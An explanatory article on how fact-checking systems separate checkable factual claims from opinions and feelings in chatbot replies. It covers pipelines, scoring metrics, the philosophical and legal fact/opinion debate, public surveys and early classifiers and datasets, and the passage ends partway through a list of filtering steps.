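# Separating checkable factual claims from opinions and feelings in chatbot replies before fact-checking them

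## Why a fact-checker must first decide what to check

Automated fact-checking uses software to check whether evidence supports the statements in a text. The field developed around news and political speech. According to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021), a professional may need several hours or even days to check one claim by hand. Far more claims appear each day than people can check. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer people in conversation. A chatbot uses a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous number of examples and can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one.

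Evidence can confirm or refute only part of what a chatbot reply contains. Alongside dates, places and numbers, a reply may greet the user, praise a band, recommend a restaurant or express delight at the question. Fact-checking software therefore needs to pick out what to check before it searches for evidence. Newsrooms do a similar kind of triage, ranking claims by importance because of deadlines. With a chatbot reply, the software must first decide whether a given sentence holds a checkable claim at all, meaning a statement specific enough for publicly available evidence to settle.

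### From reply to verdict

A fact-checking pipeline is a chain of steps in which each step works on the output of the one before. Guo and colleagues divide it into claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification. For a chatbot reply it helps to list the splitting of the text separately:

1. Split the reply into sentences, and often split the sentences into short single claims (decomposition).
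2. Choose which sentences or claims to check (triage).
3. Search the web, or a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, for passages that bear on each chosen claim.
4. Compare the claim with those passages and give a verdict.

Fact-checking methods differ in whether they split a reply into claims before or after choosing what to check. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) lays out eight steps for chatbot replies. The first steps break the reply into single claims and rewrite each one so that a reader can understand it alone, for instance by replacing "it" with "Canada" (decontextualisation). The results are then sorted into factual claims, opinions, non-claims such as questions, and everything else. The last steps correct the false claims and reassemble the reply. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) counts nine stages in the work of human fact-checkers, from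 monitoring public debate to correcting a verdict after publication, and finds that automated systems cover only some of them.

Most systems choose among three verdicts. *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes this scheme, which many systems took from FEVER, a 2018 collection of claims with evidence from Wikipedia. A claim is labelled "supported" if the evidence confirms it, "refuted" if the evidence contradicts it, and "not enough information" if the evidence cannot settle it. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because the software usually doesn't check whether its sources are reliable.

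A fact-checker must distinguish "refuted" from "not enough information". If a guidebook to Ireland leaves out a certain pub, that doesn't mean the pub doesn't exist. The checking instructions in *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of encyclopedia articles written by a language model, allow a claim to be marked "refuted" only if a passage contradicts it. Without this rule, a judging model could mark claims as false just because evidence was missing, which would inflate the error rate.

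Triage should ignore whether a sentence is true, because dropping sentences that look false would discard the errors the pipeline is meant to find. "Cork is the capital of Ireland" should pass as easily as "Dublin is the capital of Ireland", since the same reference book settles both. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, told the people labelling sentences for their study not to judge whether a sentence was true or look for evidence. The instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) give a language model a similar rule.

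Triage in this sense means picking out claims that can be checked, whether or not they are worth anyone's time. "Water is wet" is checkable, but hardly anyone wants it checked. Researchers use the term "check-worthiness" for whether a claim is worth checking, and some systems filter for both properties at once.

### One reply, checked twice

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for tips on spending a week in Ireland, and it answers: "Hello, and thanks for your question! I love the west of Ireland. Dublin is the capital of the Republic. The Cliffs of Moher are in County Kerry, and the view from the top is breathtaking. Galway is a lovelier city than Dublin. Pack a good raincoat."

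The reply's only factual error is the location of the cliffs, which are in County Clare. The error appears in a mixed sentence, one that joins a checkable claim to something evidence cannot settle. The table shows what a pipeline might return.

| Part of the reply | Kind | Verdict without triage | Verdict with triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello, and thanks | Greeting | Not enough information | None |
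| I love the west | Report of feeling | Not enough information | None |
| Dublin is the capital | Plain fact | Supported | Supported |
| Cliffs in Kerry, breathtaking view | Mixed sentence | Refuted as a whole | Refuted, for the county only |
| Galway is lovelier | Opinion | Not enough information | None |
| Pack a raincoat | Advice | Not enough information | None |

Without triage, the software runs six searches, four of which cannot settle anything. The verdicts in the third column are also optimistic. A search for "I love the west of Ireland" will find travel blogs by people who love it too, and a judging model could easily mark the sentence "supported", although the blogs are not evidence about the chatbot. Kim and colleagues found that filler words can also misdirect the search. The mixed sentence gets a verdict that is right about the county but seems to cover the view too.

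With triage, the software runs two searches. It drops the greeting, the feeling, the opinion and the advice, and cuts the mixed sentence down to its claim about the county. The user then gets one warning, in the right place. The instructions in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of the summaries above Google's search results, include the same step of extracting only the specific fact when it is buried in generic language. A cruder triage step might treat the whole sentence as an opinion because it contains the word "breathtaking", and drop it. The user would then get no warning and would drive to Kerry by mistake.

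### How the choice moves the score

Many checkers score a reply by the share of its claims that the evidence supports, as *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) does. A longer reply of ten sentences can show how triage affects this score. Six of the sentences hold one checkable claim each, and five of those claims are true. In this example, the search and the verdicts work perfectly, so any difference in the score comes from triage.

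Suppose a chatbot reply has ten sentences, of which five are true claims, one is a false claim, and four can't be checked. If the fact-checker checks all ten and counts the uncheckable ones as failures, the reply scores 5/10, the same as a reply with ten factual claims, half of them wrong. Removing the four uncheckable sentences first gives a fair score of 5/6, or 83%. But if the false claim is removed too, the same reply scores 5/5 and the fact-checker misses the error.

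A fact-checking system with only two categories, supported and unsupported, will count an opinion as a failure unless opinions are removed first. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) asked people to judge 320 claims against search results. The evidence contradicted only 9 claims and left 135 undecided, so for later experiments they merged both groups into a single "unsupported" category. This is sensible if uncheckable statements have already been filtered out, but otherwise a figure of speech is counted the same way as a falsehood. Song and colleagues criticise earlier methods for this reason, because checking everything can unfairly penalise a model for content that was never factual. Min and colleagues had tried to avoid the problem by testing only biographies, which they expected to contain little subjective content. When they examined 30 statements labelled "not supported" from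 PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine, they found that five were subjective. The sample is tiny, but it comes from a kind of text chosen for its objectivity.

A third verdict, "not enough information", does not separate personal statements from factual claims that the evidence leaves unsettled. *DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of replies to someone who has family in Ireland. One speaker has never been but wants to go, which is personal information. Another has heard that Ireland is the most popular tourist location in Europe, which is a factual claim that the paper's evidence does not settle. Both replies receive the same verdict, and only a separate label for checkability tells them apart.

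A "not enough information" verdict can also result from a fault in the checker. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) examined 34 claims that had wrongly received this verdict in a test where evidence was easy to find. For 33 of them, the judging model already had the complete evidence. In 15 cases the model abstained, and in 18 the system's own validation rules overturned the model's decision. Statements given this verdict may therefore include opinions, obscure facts and claims the system misjudged, and triage can at least keep the opinions out.

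### What each mistake costs

A triage step can mistakenly keep statements that evidence cannot settle or drop statements that it can. Keeping too many leads to unnecessary searches and false alarms. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, calculated the workload of Song and colleagues' method, which checks claims one at a time. An average reply of 14 sentences yields 23 claims. The method uses 14 model calls to extract them, 23 searches and 23 more model calls to judge them, for a total of about 60 operations and 100 seconds. Each opinion kept by mistake adds a search and a model call. Human checking is more expensive, at about 7.50 US dollars per claim in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026). False alarms also affect users, because a warning next to "I love the west of Ireland" teaches them to ignore warnings.

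The choice of method for extracting claims can nearly triple the number to check. In *WildClaims*, Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) ran two existing extraction methods, both using the same language model, on the same 3,000 ChatGPT conversations. One returned 31,108 claims and the other 90,797.

A fact-checker that drops too many claims misses errors. Song and colleagues found that the relevance filter in SAFE, a method Wei and colleagues published in 2024, removed claims that a checker could have verified. Such omissions are harder to notice than false alarms, because readers can see a silly verdict on a greeting, but a dropped claim gets no verdict. Later steps cannot repair the omission because they never receive the claim.

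### Measuring triage

Four measures describe how well a triage step sorts sentences. In the earlier example of ten sentences, the step might keep the five true claims and two opinions, and drop the false claim and the other two uncheckable sentences.

Precision is the share of kept sentences that hold a claim, here 5/7, or 71%. Recall is the share of claim-holding sentences that the step kept, 5/6 or 83%. Specificity is the share of sentences without a claim that the step dropped, 2/4 or 50%. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

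F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 77%

The next table compares this step with three others. The last column gives the reply's score, counting every kept opinion as a failure.

| What triage keeps | Precision | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Score of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten sentences | 60% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 5/10 |
| The six claims | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5/6 |
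| The five true claims | 100% | 83% | 100% | 91% | 5/5 |
| The five true claims and two opinions | 71% | 83% | 50% | 77% | 5/7 |

Doing no triage gives an F1 of 75%, because most of the sentences contain a claim. One triage step gets 91% even though it hides the reply's only error from the fact-checker. Recall depends on how many claims are missed, regardless of which ones, so a triage step can score well on all four measures and still miss the claim that most needed checking.

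The first of these effects shows up in real data. Metropolitansky and Larson compared several methods on answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, in which 63% of the sentences held a factual claim. Keeping every sentence would give an F1 of about 77%. SAFE nearly did that, with a recall of 99.5%, a specificity of 6.5% and an F1 of 78.2%. The method of Song and colleagues erred the other way, with a recall of 67.8%, a specificity of 97.9% and an F1 of 80.2%. Their F1 scores differ by only two points, even though SAFE kept nearly every sentence and the other method missed almost a third of the sentences with claims.

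Whether to favor recall or precision depends on the use. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) instructs the language model to "prefer recall over precision" during extraction, which makes sense if a missed error is worse than a wasted search. A tool that shows users warnings may need to favor precision.

All these measures depend on having a correct label for every sentence, but the labels come from people, who disagree. Raw agreement overstates how consistent they are because some agreement happens by chance. If two people each call 60% of sentences checkable and assign the labels at random, they will still agree about half the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

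Suppose two people label the ten sentences. Each marks six as checkable, but only five of those are the same, so they disagree on two of the ten sentences, a rate of 0.20. Together they gave 12 "checkable" labels and 8 "uncheckable" ones. Two labels drawn at random from those 20 would differ with a probability of 0.505. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.505, or about 0.60, well below the raw agreement of 80%.

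In the study by Metropolitansky and Larson, agreement between the three annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.44 in the first practice round. After they discussed their disagreements, it rose to 0.54 in the second round and 0.72 on the main set. Alpha was 0.86 on the 82% of sentences where both people labelling the sentence felt confident. Any remaining disagreements in the main set were settled with the label of the one annotator who was also an author of the study, so a program's score on the hardest sentences partly reflects how well it matches that person's judgement.

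## How facts, opinions and feelings were told apart before chatbots

Annotators who sort sentences for a fact-checker disagree partly because people use the words "fact" and "opinion" in several senses. One annotator may call a sentence an opinion because nobody could prove it, and another because people argue about it. Philosophers, judges, pollsters and programmers all ran into this problem before anyone tried to fact-check a chatbot.

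### Three questions about one sentence

Three questions help to sort a sentence: whether it can be true or false, whether publicly available evidence can settle which it is, and whether it matters enough for anyone to check. The answer can be yes to one question and no to another, as four everyday sentences show.

| Sentence | Can it be true or false? | Can public evidence settle it? | Is it worth checking? |
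|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel sad" | Yes | No | Rarely |
| "Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band" | Disputed | Only if the speaker names a standard | Rarely |
| "It will rain tomorrow" | Yes | Not until tomorrow | If someone's plans depend on it |
| "He is a liar" | Yes | Sometimes, once it is clear who lied about what | Often |

Philosophers disagree about whether a judgement of taste, such as the one about Guns N' Roses, can be true. The word "greatest" is also unclear. Sales figures will settle the matter if the speaker means "sold the most records", but not if the speaker means "made the most exciting music". In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) separate these two problems. They call a sentence ambiguous if a reader lacks the information to interpret it, and "polyphonic" if its meaning is clear but several views of it are valid. Asking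 the speaker what they mean can resolve ambiguity, but people who agree on what "exciting" means will still prefer different bands.

Annotators also differ in how much precision they demand. *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) counts "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" as verifiable because rankings and surveys could guide a check, though it grants that the sentence may only express a feeling about the university. By that reasoning, "one of the greatest rock bands" might also count as verifiable, since magazines rank bands. A stricter annotator would accept neither claim as verifiable unless the speaker named a ranking.

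The forecast "it will rain tomorrow" has a plain meaning, but nobody can check it today, whereas anyone can by tomorrow night. A fact-checker can look up the official forecast today, but "the weather service gives a 70% chance of rain" is a different claim from "it will rain". A program that reads the sentence a week later has the evidence it needs if it knows which day "tomorrow" was.

Someone who says "He is a liar" accuses a man of saying something he knew was false. To check the accusation, one must first find out who he is and which statement the speaker means. Records may then show that the statement was false, but it is harder to establish whether he knew that at the time.

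A claim's importance depends much more on who hears it and when than on its wording. A forecast of rain tomorrow matters to a farmer with hay on the ground but to hardly anyone staying indoors.

### Why evidence cannot reach a feeling

*A Comprehensive Grammar of the English Language* (1985), by Randolph Quirk and colleagues, uses "private state" for a state of mind or body that outsiders cannot observe or verify, which is why a sentence like "I feel sad" is hard to check. In the book's example, others can observe a person asserting that God exists, but not the belief itself. Emotions, wishes, perceptions and sensations such as an itch are also private states. Janyce Wiebe, a computer scientist who studied how texts convey a point of view, brought the term into language processing in the 1990s.

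A sentence about a private state can still be true or false. "I feel sad" is false if the speaker is cheerful and wants sympathy. Hutchins and Kelley (2023) make a similar point about tastes in *Fact and Opinion*, where they say it is a fact that a friend who loves chocolate likes chocolate. Claims about feelings are hard to fact-check because only the speaker feels the sadness directly, and everyone else has to infer it from a face, a tone of voice or a change of habits. A close friend may do this well, but a program that searches the web will find nothing about how this person feels this morning.

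Researchers have disagreed about whether sentences reporting the speaker's own feelings are subjective. According to *A Corpus for Sentence-Level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles* (Antici, Galassi and colleagues, 2023), Wiebe and colleagues in 1999 called a sentence objective if its main intention was to present facts, and subjective if it conveyed the speaker's evaluations, opinions, emotions or speculations. "I feel sad" therefore counted as subjective. Antici and colleagues count it as objective. They argue that authors are the most reliable source on their own emotions, and that the emotion in such a sentence is its content and does not colour a message about something else. Under their rules, "I was furious about the vote" would be objective, while "The vote was a disgrace" would be subjective.

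Both schemes are coherent, because they serve different purposes. Wiebe and colleagues were looking for the speaker's perspective, while Antici and colleagues wanted sentences from which a reader can take information directly. But neither scheme sorts sentences by whether outside evidence could settle them. A fact-checker that keeps every sentence labelled "objective" under the later rules will send "I feel sad" to a search engine. The argument from reliability also depends on the speaker having feelings to report, which is in doubt when the speaker is a machine.

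### Are fact and opinion opposites?

The philosopher John Corvino (2014) argues in *The Fact/Opinion Distinction* that the contrast schools teach between fact and opinion has no clear meaning and that people should stop using it. Most people sort his first examples easily. The ones they call facts include "There is beer in my refrigerator" and "The earth revolves around the sun." The ones they call opinions include "Wine tastes better than beer," "The earth was created by an omnipotent God," "Genocide is wrong" and a prediction about the next presidential election. But they have trouble stating the rule they used when Corvino asks for it.

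He then considers the rules they might offer. Facts cannot just be true statements, because "There is beer in the refrigerator" may be false, and most people think "Genocide is wrong" is true. Facts also cannot be the statements nobody disputes, because "The earth revolves around the sun" would then have been an opinion in the Middle Ages, and "The earth is flat" would be a fact among people who believe it. Provability has a similar weakness, since a proof of God's existence may convince one listener but not another.

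Corvino argues that people confuse the distinction between fact and opinion with three others. The first is between belief and reality, but every statement expresses a belief, including the one about the beer. The second is between subjective matters, which depend on someone's mind, and objective ones, which don't. By that test, "God created the earth" is a factual claim rather than an opinion, because it either happened or didn't, whatever anyone believes. The third is between describing the world and evaluating it. That would explain why people call "Genocide is wrong" an opinion, but not why they also call an election forecast one, since a forecast evaluates nothing.

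His own solution is to call a statement factual if its content is objective and the available evidence supports it well, and an opinion otherwise. This may suit a classroom, where the aim is to stop pupils from accepting claims without evidence, but it would not work for fact-checking. "Cork is the capital of Ireland" has objective content but no good evidence behind it, so it would count as an opinion and would not be checked. The sentence about the beer in the refrigerator causes the opposite problem, because nearly everyone calls it factual but no public source can confirm it.

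Hutchins and Kelley give the best reply to Corvino. They accept most of his criticism, including the point that opinions can be true or false. Whether abolishing slavery was the main cause of the American Civil War is a matter of opinion, and so is a doctor's diagnosis of a difficult case, but two doctors who diagnose the same case differently cannot both be right. However, they deny that a distinction needs a single rule to be useful. "Mud" is not a term in chemistry, nor "weed" in botany, but walkers and gardeners use both words successfully. People learn such words from examples and recognise typical cases long before they can define them.

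On this view, several differences together distinguish factual statements from opinions. The evidence for factual statements is clear, usually well known, and can settle them decisively, while opinions rest on longer arguments and more interpretation. People also agree much more about factual statements. Some cases are typical and others borderline, just as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and a statement can move from one category to the other as knowledge grows. Early claims about how easily COVID-19 spread were opinions, and some have since become factual.

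This explains why annotators agree on easy sentences and disagree on the rest. It also helps fact-checkers by identifying some statements as ones that evidence can settle decisively. Whether people agree about a statement is a poor guide to whether evidence can settle it. People argue about whether a tetanus vaccine causes infertility, for example, but medical evidence can settle the question. A triage step that treated disputed statements as opinions would skip many of the claims that most need checking.

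### "In my opinion" before the Supreme Court

Judges in libel cases have had to decide what difference the words "in my opinion" make. In 1974 a brawl broke out at a high school wrestling match in Ohio. The home team's coach, Michael Milkovich, testified about it at a hearing and later in court. A local sports columnist then wrote that everyone who had been at the match knew in his heart that Milkovich had lied under oath. Milkovich sued, and after years of litigation the Ohio courts ruled for the newspaper because they considered the column opinion. They reached that conclusion partly because the column carried the columnist's name in the headline and appeared on a sports page, where readers expect exaggeration.

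In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the US Supreme Court reversed the decision by seven votes to two. The majority refused to create a separate constitutional protection for anything a writer labels as opinion. The Court reasoned that someone who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies knowledge of facts that show Jones told an untruth. Adding "in my opinion" does not remove that implication, and the sentence can hurt Jones as much as the bare accusation. The accusation against Milkovich could also be checked by comparing what he said at the hearing with what he said in court.

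The Court contrasted this with a speaker who says that, in his opinion, a mayor shows abysmal ignorance by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin. That remark is at least as rude, but the Court said it could not support a libel suit because it implies no fact that anyone could prove false. Both speakers say "in my opinion", so that phrase doesn't explain the difference. The Court also protects language that no reasonable reader would take as fact. In an earlier case, it had found that calling a developer's tough bargaining with a city "blackmail" was obvious exaggeration. "He is a liar" may therefore be a factual accusation in a column about perjury but only an insult in a shouting match.

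According to a footnote in the ruling, "I think Jones lied" can be false because Jones didn't lie or because the speaker doesn't think he did. Libel suits normally turn on whether Jones lied. The speaker's belief can also matter, because some plaintiffs must show that the writer knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. A court can therefore seek evidence about a private state such as belief by questioning witnesses under oath, but a fact-checker with a search engine can only check what Jones did.

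Hutchins and Kelley write that libel law rests on the distinction between fact and opinion, but the Supreme Court majority in *Milkovich* called that division artificial and asked whether a statement implied something provably false. Automatic fact-checkers face much the same choice with "I believe hydroxychloroquine cures COVID", an example from Ni and colleagues. Their definition counts a sentence containing an opinion as a factual claim if it explicitly presents a verifiable fact. The Court's test is broader because it also covers facts that a sentence only implies.

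### How well people sort statements

In 2018 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested whether the public could tell factual statements from opinions. It showed 5,035 adults in the United States five of each, all on news topics. Respondents classified each statement as factual, whether or not they thought it was accurate, or as an opinion, whether or not they agreed with it. Most people got at least three of the five right in each group, but far fewer got all five.

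*Fact-opinion differentiation* (Mettler and Mondak, 2024) reused the ten Pew statements and added two. The polling firm YouGov put them to 2,500 respondents in March 2019. The table gives the percentage of respondents who sorted each statement correctly, for some of the statements.

| Statement | Correct answer | Pew, 2018 | Mettler and Mondak, 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama was born in the US | Factual | 77% | 70% |
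| Immigrants in the US illegally have some constitutional rights | Factual | 54% | 54% |
| The Earth is 5,000 to 10,000 years old | Factual, but false | Not asked | 26% |
| Abortion should be legal in most cases | Opinion | 80% | 73% |
| Democracy is the greatest form of government | Opinion | 69% | 58% |
| Diversity helps make America great | Opinion | Not asked | 48% |

Across the ten shared statements, respondents were right 69.3% of the time in the Pew survey and 64.6% in the later one. Mettler and Mondak warn against treating such scores as decent, since guessing would give 50%. In their survey, 45.7% of respondents got six or fewer of the twelve right, which is no better than chance. If everyone had guessed at random, about 61% would have scored that low, so the public as a whole did only a little better than guessing.

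The statement about the Earth's age matters most for fact-checking. It is a false factual claim, but only about a quarter of respondents recognised it as factual. Mettler and Mondak suspect many respondents thought that people who believe it are wrong but entitled to their opinion. An annotator who reasons this way would label false claims as opinions, and a program trained on those labels would discard such claims instead of passing them on for fact-checking.

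Mettler and Mondak also separated partisan errors from other errors. For each party, they had chosen three factual statements and three opinions that suited its side. An answer favoured a respondent's party if it called a statement that suited that party a fact, or one that suited the other party an opinion. Respondents with seven or more such answers made partisan errors. The average respondent's score was 26.9% accuracy above chance, 28.5% partisan error and 44.6% other error. Respondents with more education or political knowledge made fewer other errors but about as many partisan ones. Those who disliked the opposing party more made more partisan errors.

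These tests probably understate how well people would sort an ordinary chatbot reply. All the statements were political, and Hutchins and Kelley find that their students do better on less controversial topics. Respondents also had only two options, even when neither fitted well. One statement that Pew coded as factual was that the militant group ISIS had lost "a significant portion" of its territory in 2017. Mettler and Mondak now consider it borderline because people can disagree about what is significant, but they kept Pew's coding because the group had lost 95% of its territory. Pew also tested two statements as borderline cases, including a claim that voter fraud had "undermined" American election results, and most respondents classified both as opinions.

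People outside the United States have this difficulty too. Goldberg and Marquart (2024), in *That's just, like, your opinion*, asked people in ten European countries to sort six statements about the European Union into facts and opinions, and found that they had considerable trouble with both.

### The first classifiers

Programmers began with newspapers, where editors had already separated some of the opinion from the news. In 2003 Hong Yu and Vasileios Hatzivassiloglou wanted to build software that could answer questions about people's opinions, so it had to tell opinions from facts. They trained a statistical classifier to separate editorials and similar pieces from ordinary news stories, with precision and recall of about 97%. Single sentences were much harder to classify, because editorials contain many facts and news stories contain some opinion. To avoid labelling thousands of sentences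 by hand, they provisionally labelled each sentence according to the kind of article it came from. They tested the results on 400 sentences that people had labelled and reported accuracy of up to 91% on their sentence-level tasks.

Naeemul Hassan, Chengkai Li and colleagues introduced ClaimBuster, a tool for fact-checkers, in 2015. It sorts sentences from US presidential debates into three classes. Non-factual sentences include opinions, beliefs and many questions. Unimportant factual sentences make claims that the public would not care to check, such as "Next Tuesday is Election Day". Check-worthy factual sentences make claims whose truth the public would want to know.

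*Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) describes how ClaimBuster scored how important a sentence was to check, using its words, their parts of speech and any names of people or places. Numbers were among the most telling signs. The score suits an editor who has time for ten checks and needs to choose the best candidates. But it doesn't separate opinions from unimportant facts, since both can score low. The labels also leaned towards the ClaimBuster team's view of importance, because journalists, students and professors did the labelling and the team kept the annotations that agreed with its own.

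Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, wanted a definition that left importance out. During the 2015 election its staff had worked with a simple one: a claim is an assertion about the world that can be checked. As volunteers collected more claims, this proved too vague. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues, who included members of the charity's staff, therefore asked annotators to choose among seven categories:

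- personal experience, such as "I can't save for a deposit"
- quantities in the past or present
- correlation or causation
- current laws or rules
- predictions
- other types of claim, such as voting records and quotations
- not a claim

The category for personal experience is wider than the linguists' private states because Full Fact defines it by the lack of publicly available information. Another example is "I woke up at 7am today". A housemate could have witnessed this, but a fact-checker cannot check it because nobody published a record. The category therefore includes both first-person reports of inner states and first-person reports of events that left no public trace. Reports of events may become checkable if the speaker publishes evidence, such as a photograph of the alarm clock.

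Eighty volunteers from the charity's newsletter labelled 6,304 sentences from the subtitles of British political television programmes, with the two preceding sentences shown for context. Agreement on the seven categories was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46. Annotators most often disagreed over whether a sentence was "not a claim" or an "other" claim. They chose personal experience for only 3% of the sentences on which a majority agreed, since politicians and presenters seldom describe their daily lives. When only some annotators chose that category, the others usually chose "not a claim". This disagreement matters little because a fact-checker would skip the sentence either way.

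For automatic detection, Konstantinovskiy and colleagues reduced the seven categories to two. Counting only quantities as claims and leaving out personal experience and predictions would have raised alpha to 0.70, but they chose a broader version, with an alpha of 0.53, to miss fewer claims. They counted quantities, causes, laws and predictions as claims, and grouped personal experience and "other" claims with the non-claims. They put the "other" claims there partly because annotators disagreed about them and partly because Full Fact seldom wrote about them, so importance again affected what counted as a claim. As a result, "She just lost a parliamentary vote" was classed as a non-claim, although it is easy to check in a public record.

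The classifier reached an F1 of 0.83, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.80. The team's best rebuilt version of ClaimBuster reached an F1 of 0.79. The difference is weak evidence that the new design is better, because ClaimBuster was designed to rank sentences by importance and the test used Full Fact's labels. Nearly half of the positive examples also came from Full Fact's own database of claims, which may differ in style from television subtitles and so be easier to spot. When the classifier had to choose among all seven categories, it found only 39% of the sentences about personal experience, a category for which it had just 124 training examples.

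Full Fact used the two-way classifier in a tool that shows live transcripts with the claims in bold. In four live sessions, the tool found every claim that the fact-checkers highlighted by hand. It also marked many claims they ignored, which is appropriate if people are to decide which claims matter.

### From check-worthiness to checkability

One reason to leave importance out is that it changes over time. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues point out that claims about the European Union mattered much more to British voters after the 2016 referendum. Ni and colleagues add that a program trained on what seemed important during the pandemic may fail on the next controversy. Whether a sentence gives enough detail to guide a search changes much less over time.

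Importance also depends on who is judging. Ni and colleagues observe that "Human-induced climate change is an immediate and severe threat" may look self-evident to a climate scientist and well worth checking to a sceptic. A charity that promises neutrality has reason not to build one group's priorities into its software. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues also had a practical reason not to rank claims by importance, because a ranking is complete only when the programme ends, while someone checking live subtitles needs a yes or no for each sentence as it appears.

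Some labels from a 2021 contest show that a tweet's check-worthiness may not match whether it can be checked. Annotators gave the label "check-worthy" to a tweet saying that Democrats and the media were using the coronavirus to scare people for political gain, although Ni and colleagues see no objective evidence that could settle what Democrats and the media intended. The annotators marked another tweet as not check-worthy, although any newspaper archive could confirm its report that Italy's prime minister had announced a national lockdown.

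For a chatbot reply, whether a claim can be checked matters more than whether it is important. A user may ask about a small town's bus timetable, which no newsroom would investigate, and still need the right answer. Newsrooms still care about importance. In *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) place check-worthiness at the start of the fact-checking process and note that experts have repeatedly stressed its value to them.

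When annotators judge whether a sentence can be checked, they can argue from the sentence itself, without first agreeing on what the public ought to care about. They still disagree, as Full Fact's alpha of 0.53 shows.

### The CheckThat! contests on subjective sentences

CheckThat! is a yearly contest in which research teams run their programs on the same data. From 2023 to 2025 it included a task on telling subjective from objective sentences in news articles, using the guidelines of Antici and colleagues. In 2025 the best macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.81 in English. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues (2025) report in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* that the best scores in other languages ranged from 0.85 in German to 0.51 in Greek, for which teams had no training sentences. Their own team won in Arabic with 0.69, but they doubt the Arabic labels. An announcement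 of a World Cup broadcast was labelled subjective, while a passage praising "heroes" and denouncing "the enemy" was labelled objective. When one of them, a native speaker, relabelled a small part of the data, their score on it rose to 0.65, from below 0.55 in their earlier tests. The 2026 contest dropped the subjectivity task, kept tasks on tracing the sources of scientific claims and on checking numerical claims, and added one on writing fact-checking articles.

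A program can score high in this contest and still be poor at choosing which sentences a fact-checker should check. Following the contest's guidelines, Elbouanani and colleagues told their language models to label a statement of emotion objective if it reflects the author's beliefs or sensations and cannot be fact-checked. The guidelines also treat all quoted speech as objective, because the task concerns only the article's author. With a quoted opinion, a fact-checker would need to ask separately whether the person really said it.

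## The first attempts in dialogue, 2021 to 2023

People chatting about ice cream or pets talk about themselves far more often than politicians do on television. To build a fact-checker for conversation, researchers needed chats that contained these personal remarks as well as facts whose sources they knew.

### Conversations built on Wikipedia

Much of the early work used the same collection of chats, *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018). Pairs of crowdworkers chatted about one of 1,365 topics, such as Gouda cheese, bowling or Arnold Schwarzenegger. One, the "wizard", could read Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program picked out as the chat went on. The other, the "apprentice", played a curious learner and could not see them. Before each reply, the wizard clicked on the Wikipedia sentence that the reply would draw on, or on a button marked "no sentence used". The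 collection contains 22,311 conversations with about 202,000 turns.

The aim was to train chatbots that were knowledgeable and pleasant to talk to, so wizards were instructed to present information from Wikipedia in a fun and engaging way rather than parrot it. As a result, the speakers mixed facts with personal feelings. In a chat about armadillos, the wizard says: "I've seen them at the zoo. Armadillo means little armored one in Spanish." Wikipedia confirms the translation but contains nothing about the wizard's visit to the zoo.

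Wizards clicked "no sentence used" only 6.2% of the time, so their clicks cannot be used to label uncheckable replies. A linked sentence shows that part of a reply came from Wikipedia, but a fact-checker still has to work out which part. Chatbots trained on these conversations also picked up the personal remarks. One selected a reply from its training data that told a user it usually made its toga out of a bed sheet.

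### Formal claims in a chatty style

Many systems took their three verdicts from *FEVER*, a collection of claims that contains no remarks like "I love this band". To build it, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) gave annotators sentences from popular Wikipedia pages and asked them to write short claims, each about a single fact. The annotators then altered the claims, for instance by negating them or swapping one name for another. Annotators who had not seen the source sentence then judged the 185,445 claims against Wikipedia. They chose "not enough information" when a claim was too general or too specific for Wikipedia to settle. This verdict was therefore designed for factual claims that lacked evidence, and annotators never had to decide how to label an opinion or a feeling.

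Kim and colleagues asked whether fact-checking systems that did well on these tidy claims could handle chatty versions of them. They automatically rewrote each claim in a way that let it keep its original verdict and evidence. For example, "Kung Fu Panda was released in theaters in 2006" became "Have you watched Kung Fu Panda? It came out in 2006."

To do this, Kim and colleagues trained a language model called BART on the wizards' conversations. The model saw the Wikipedia sentence a wizard had chosen and learned to produce the wizard's reply. They then gave it FEVER claims and generated several hundred candidate rewrites of each one. Many were unusable. Some copied the claim, some changed its meaning, and some lost its subject, as when a claim about sales of the game Tetris turned into a remark that "it" had sold millions of copies. Four filters removed the bad candidates:

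1. The first removed rewrites that were almost identical to the original, which left 96.2% of the candidates.
2. The next removed rewrites that had lost the names in the claim, which left 46.4%.
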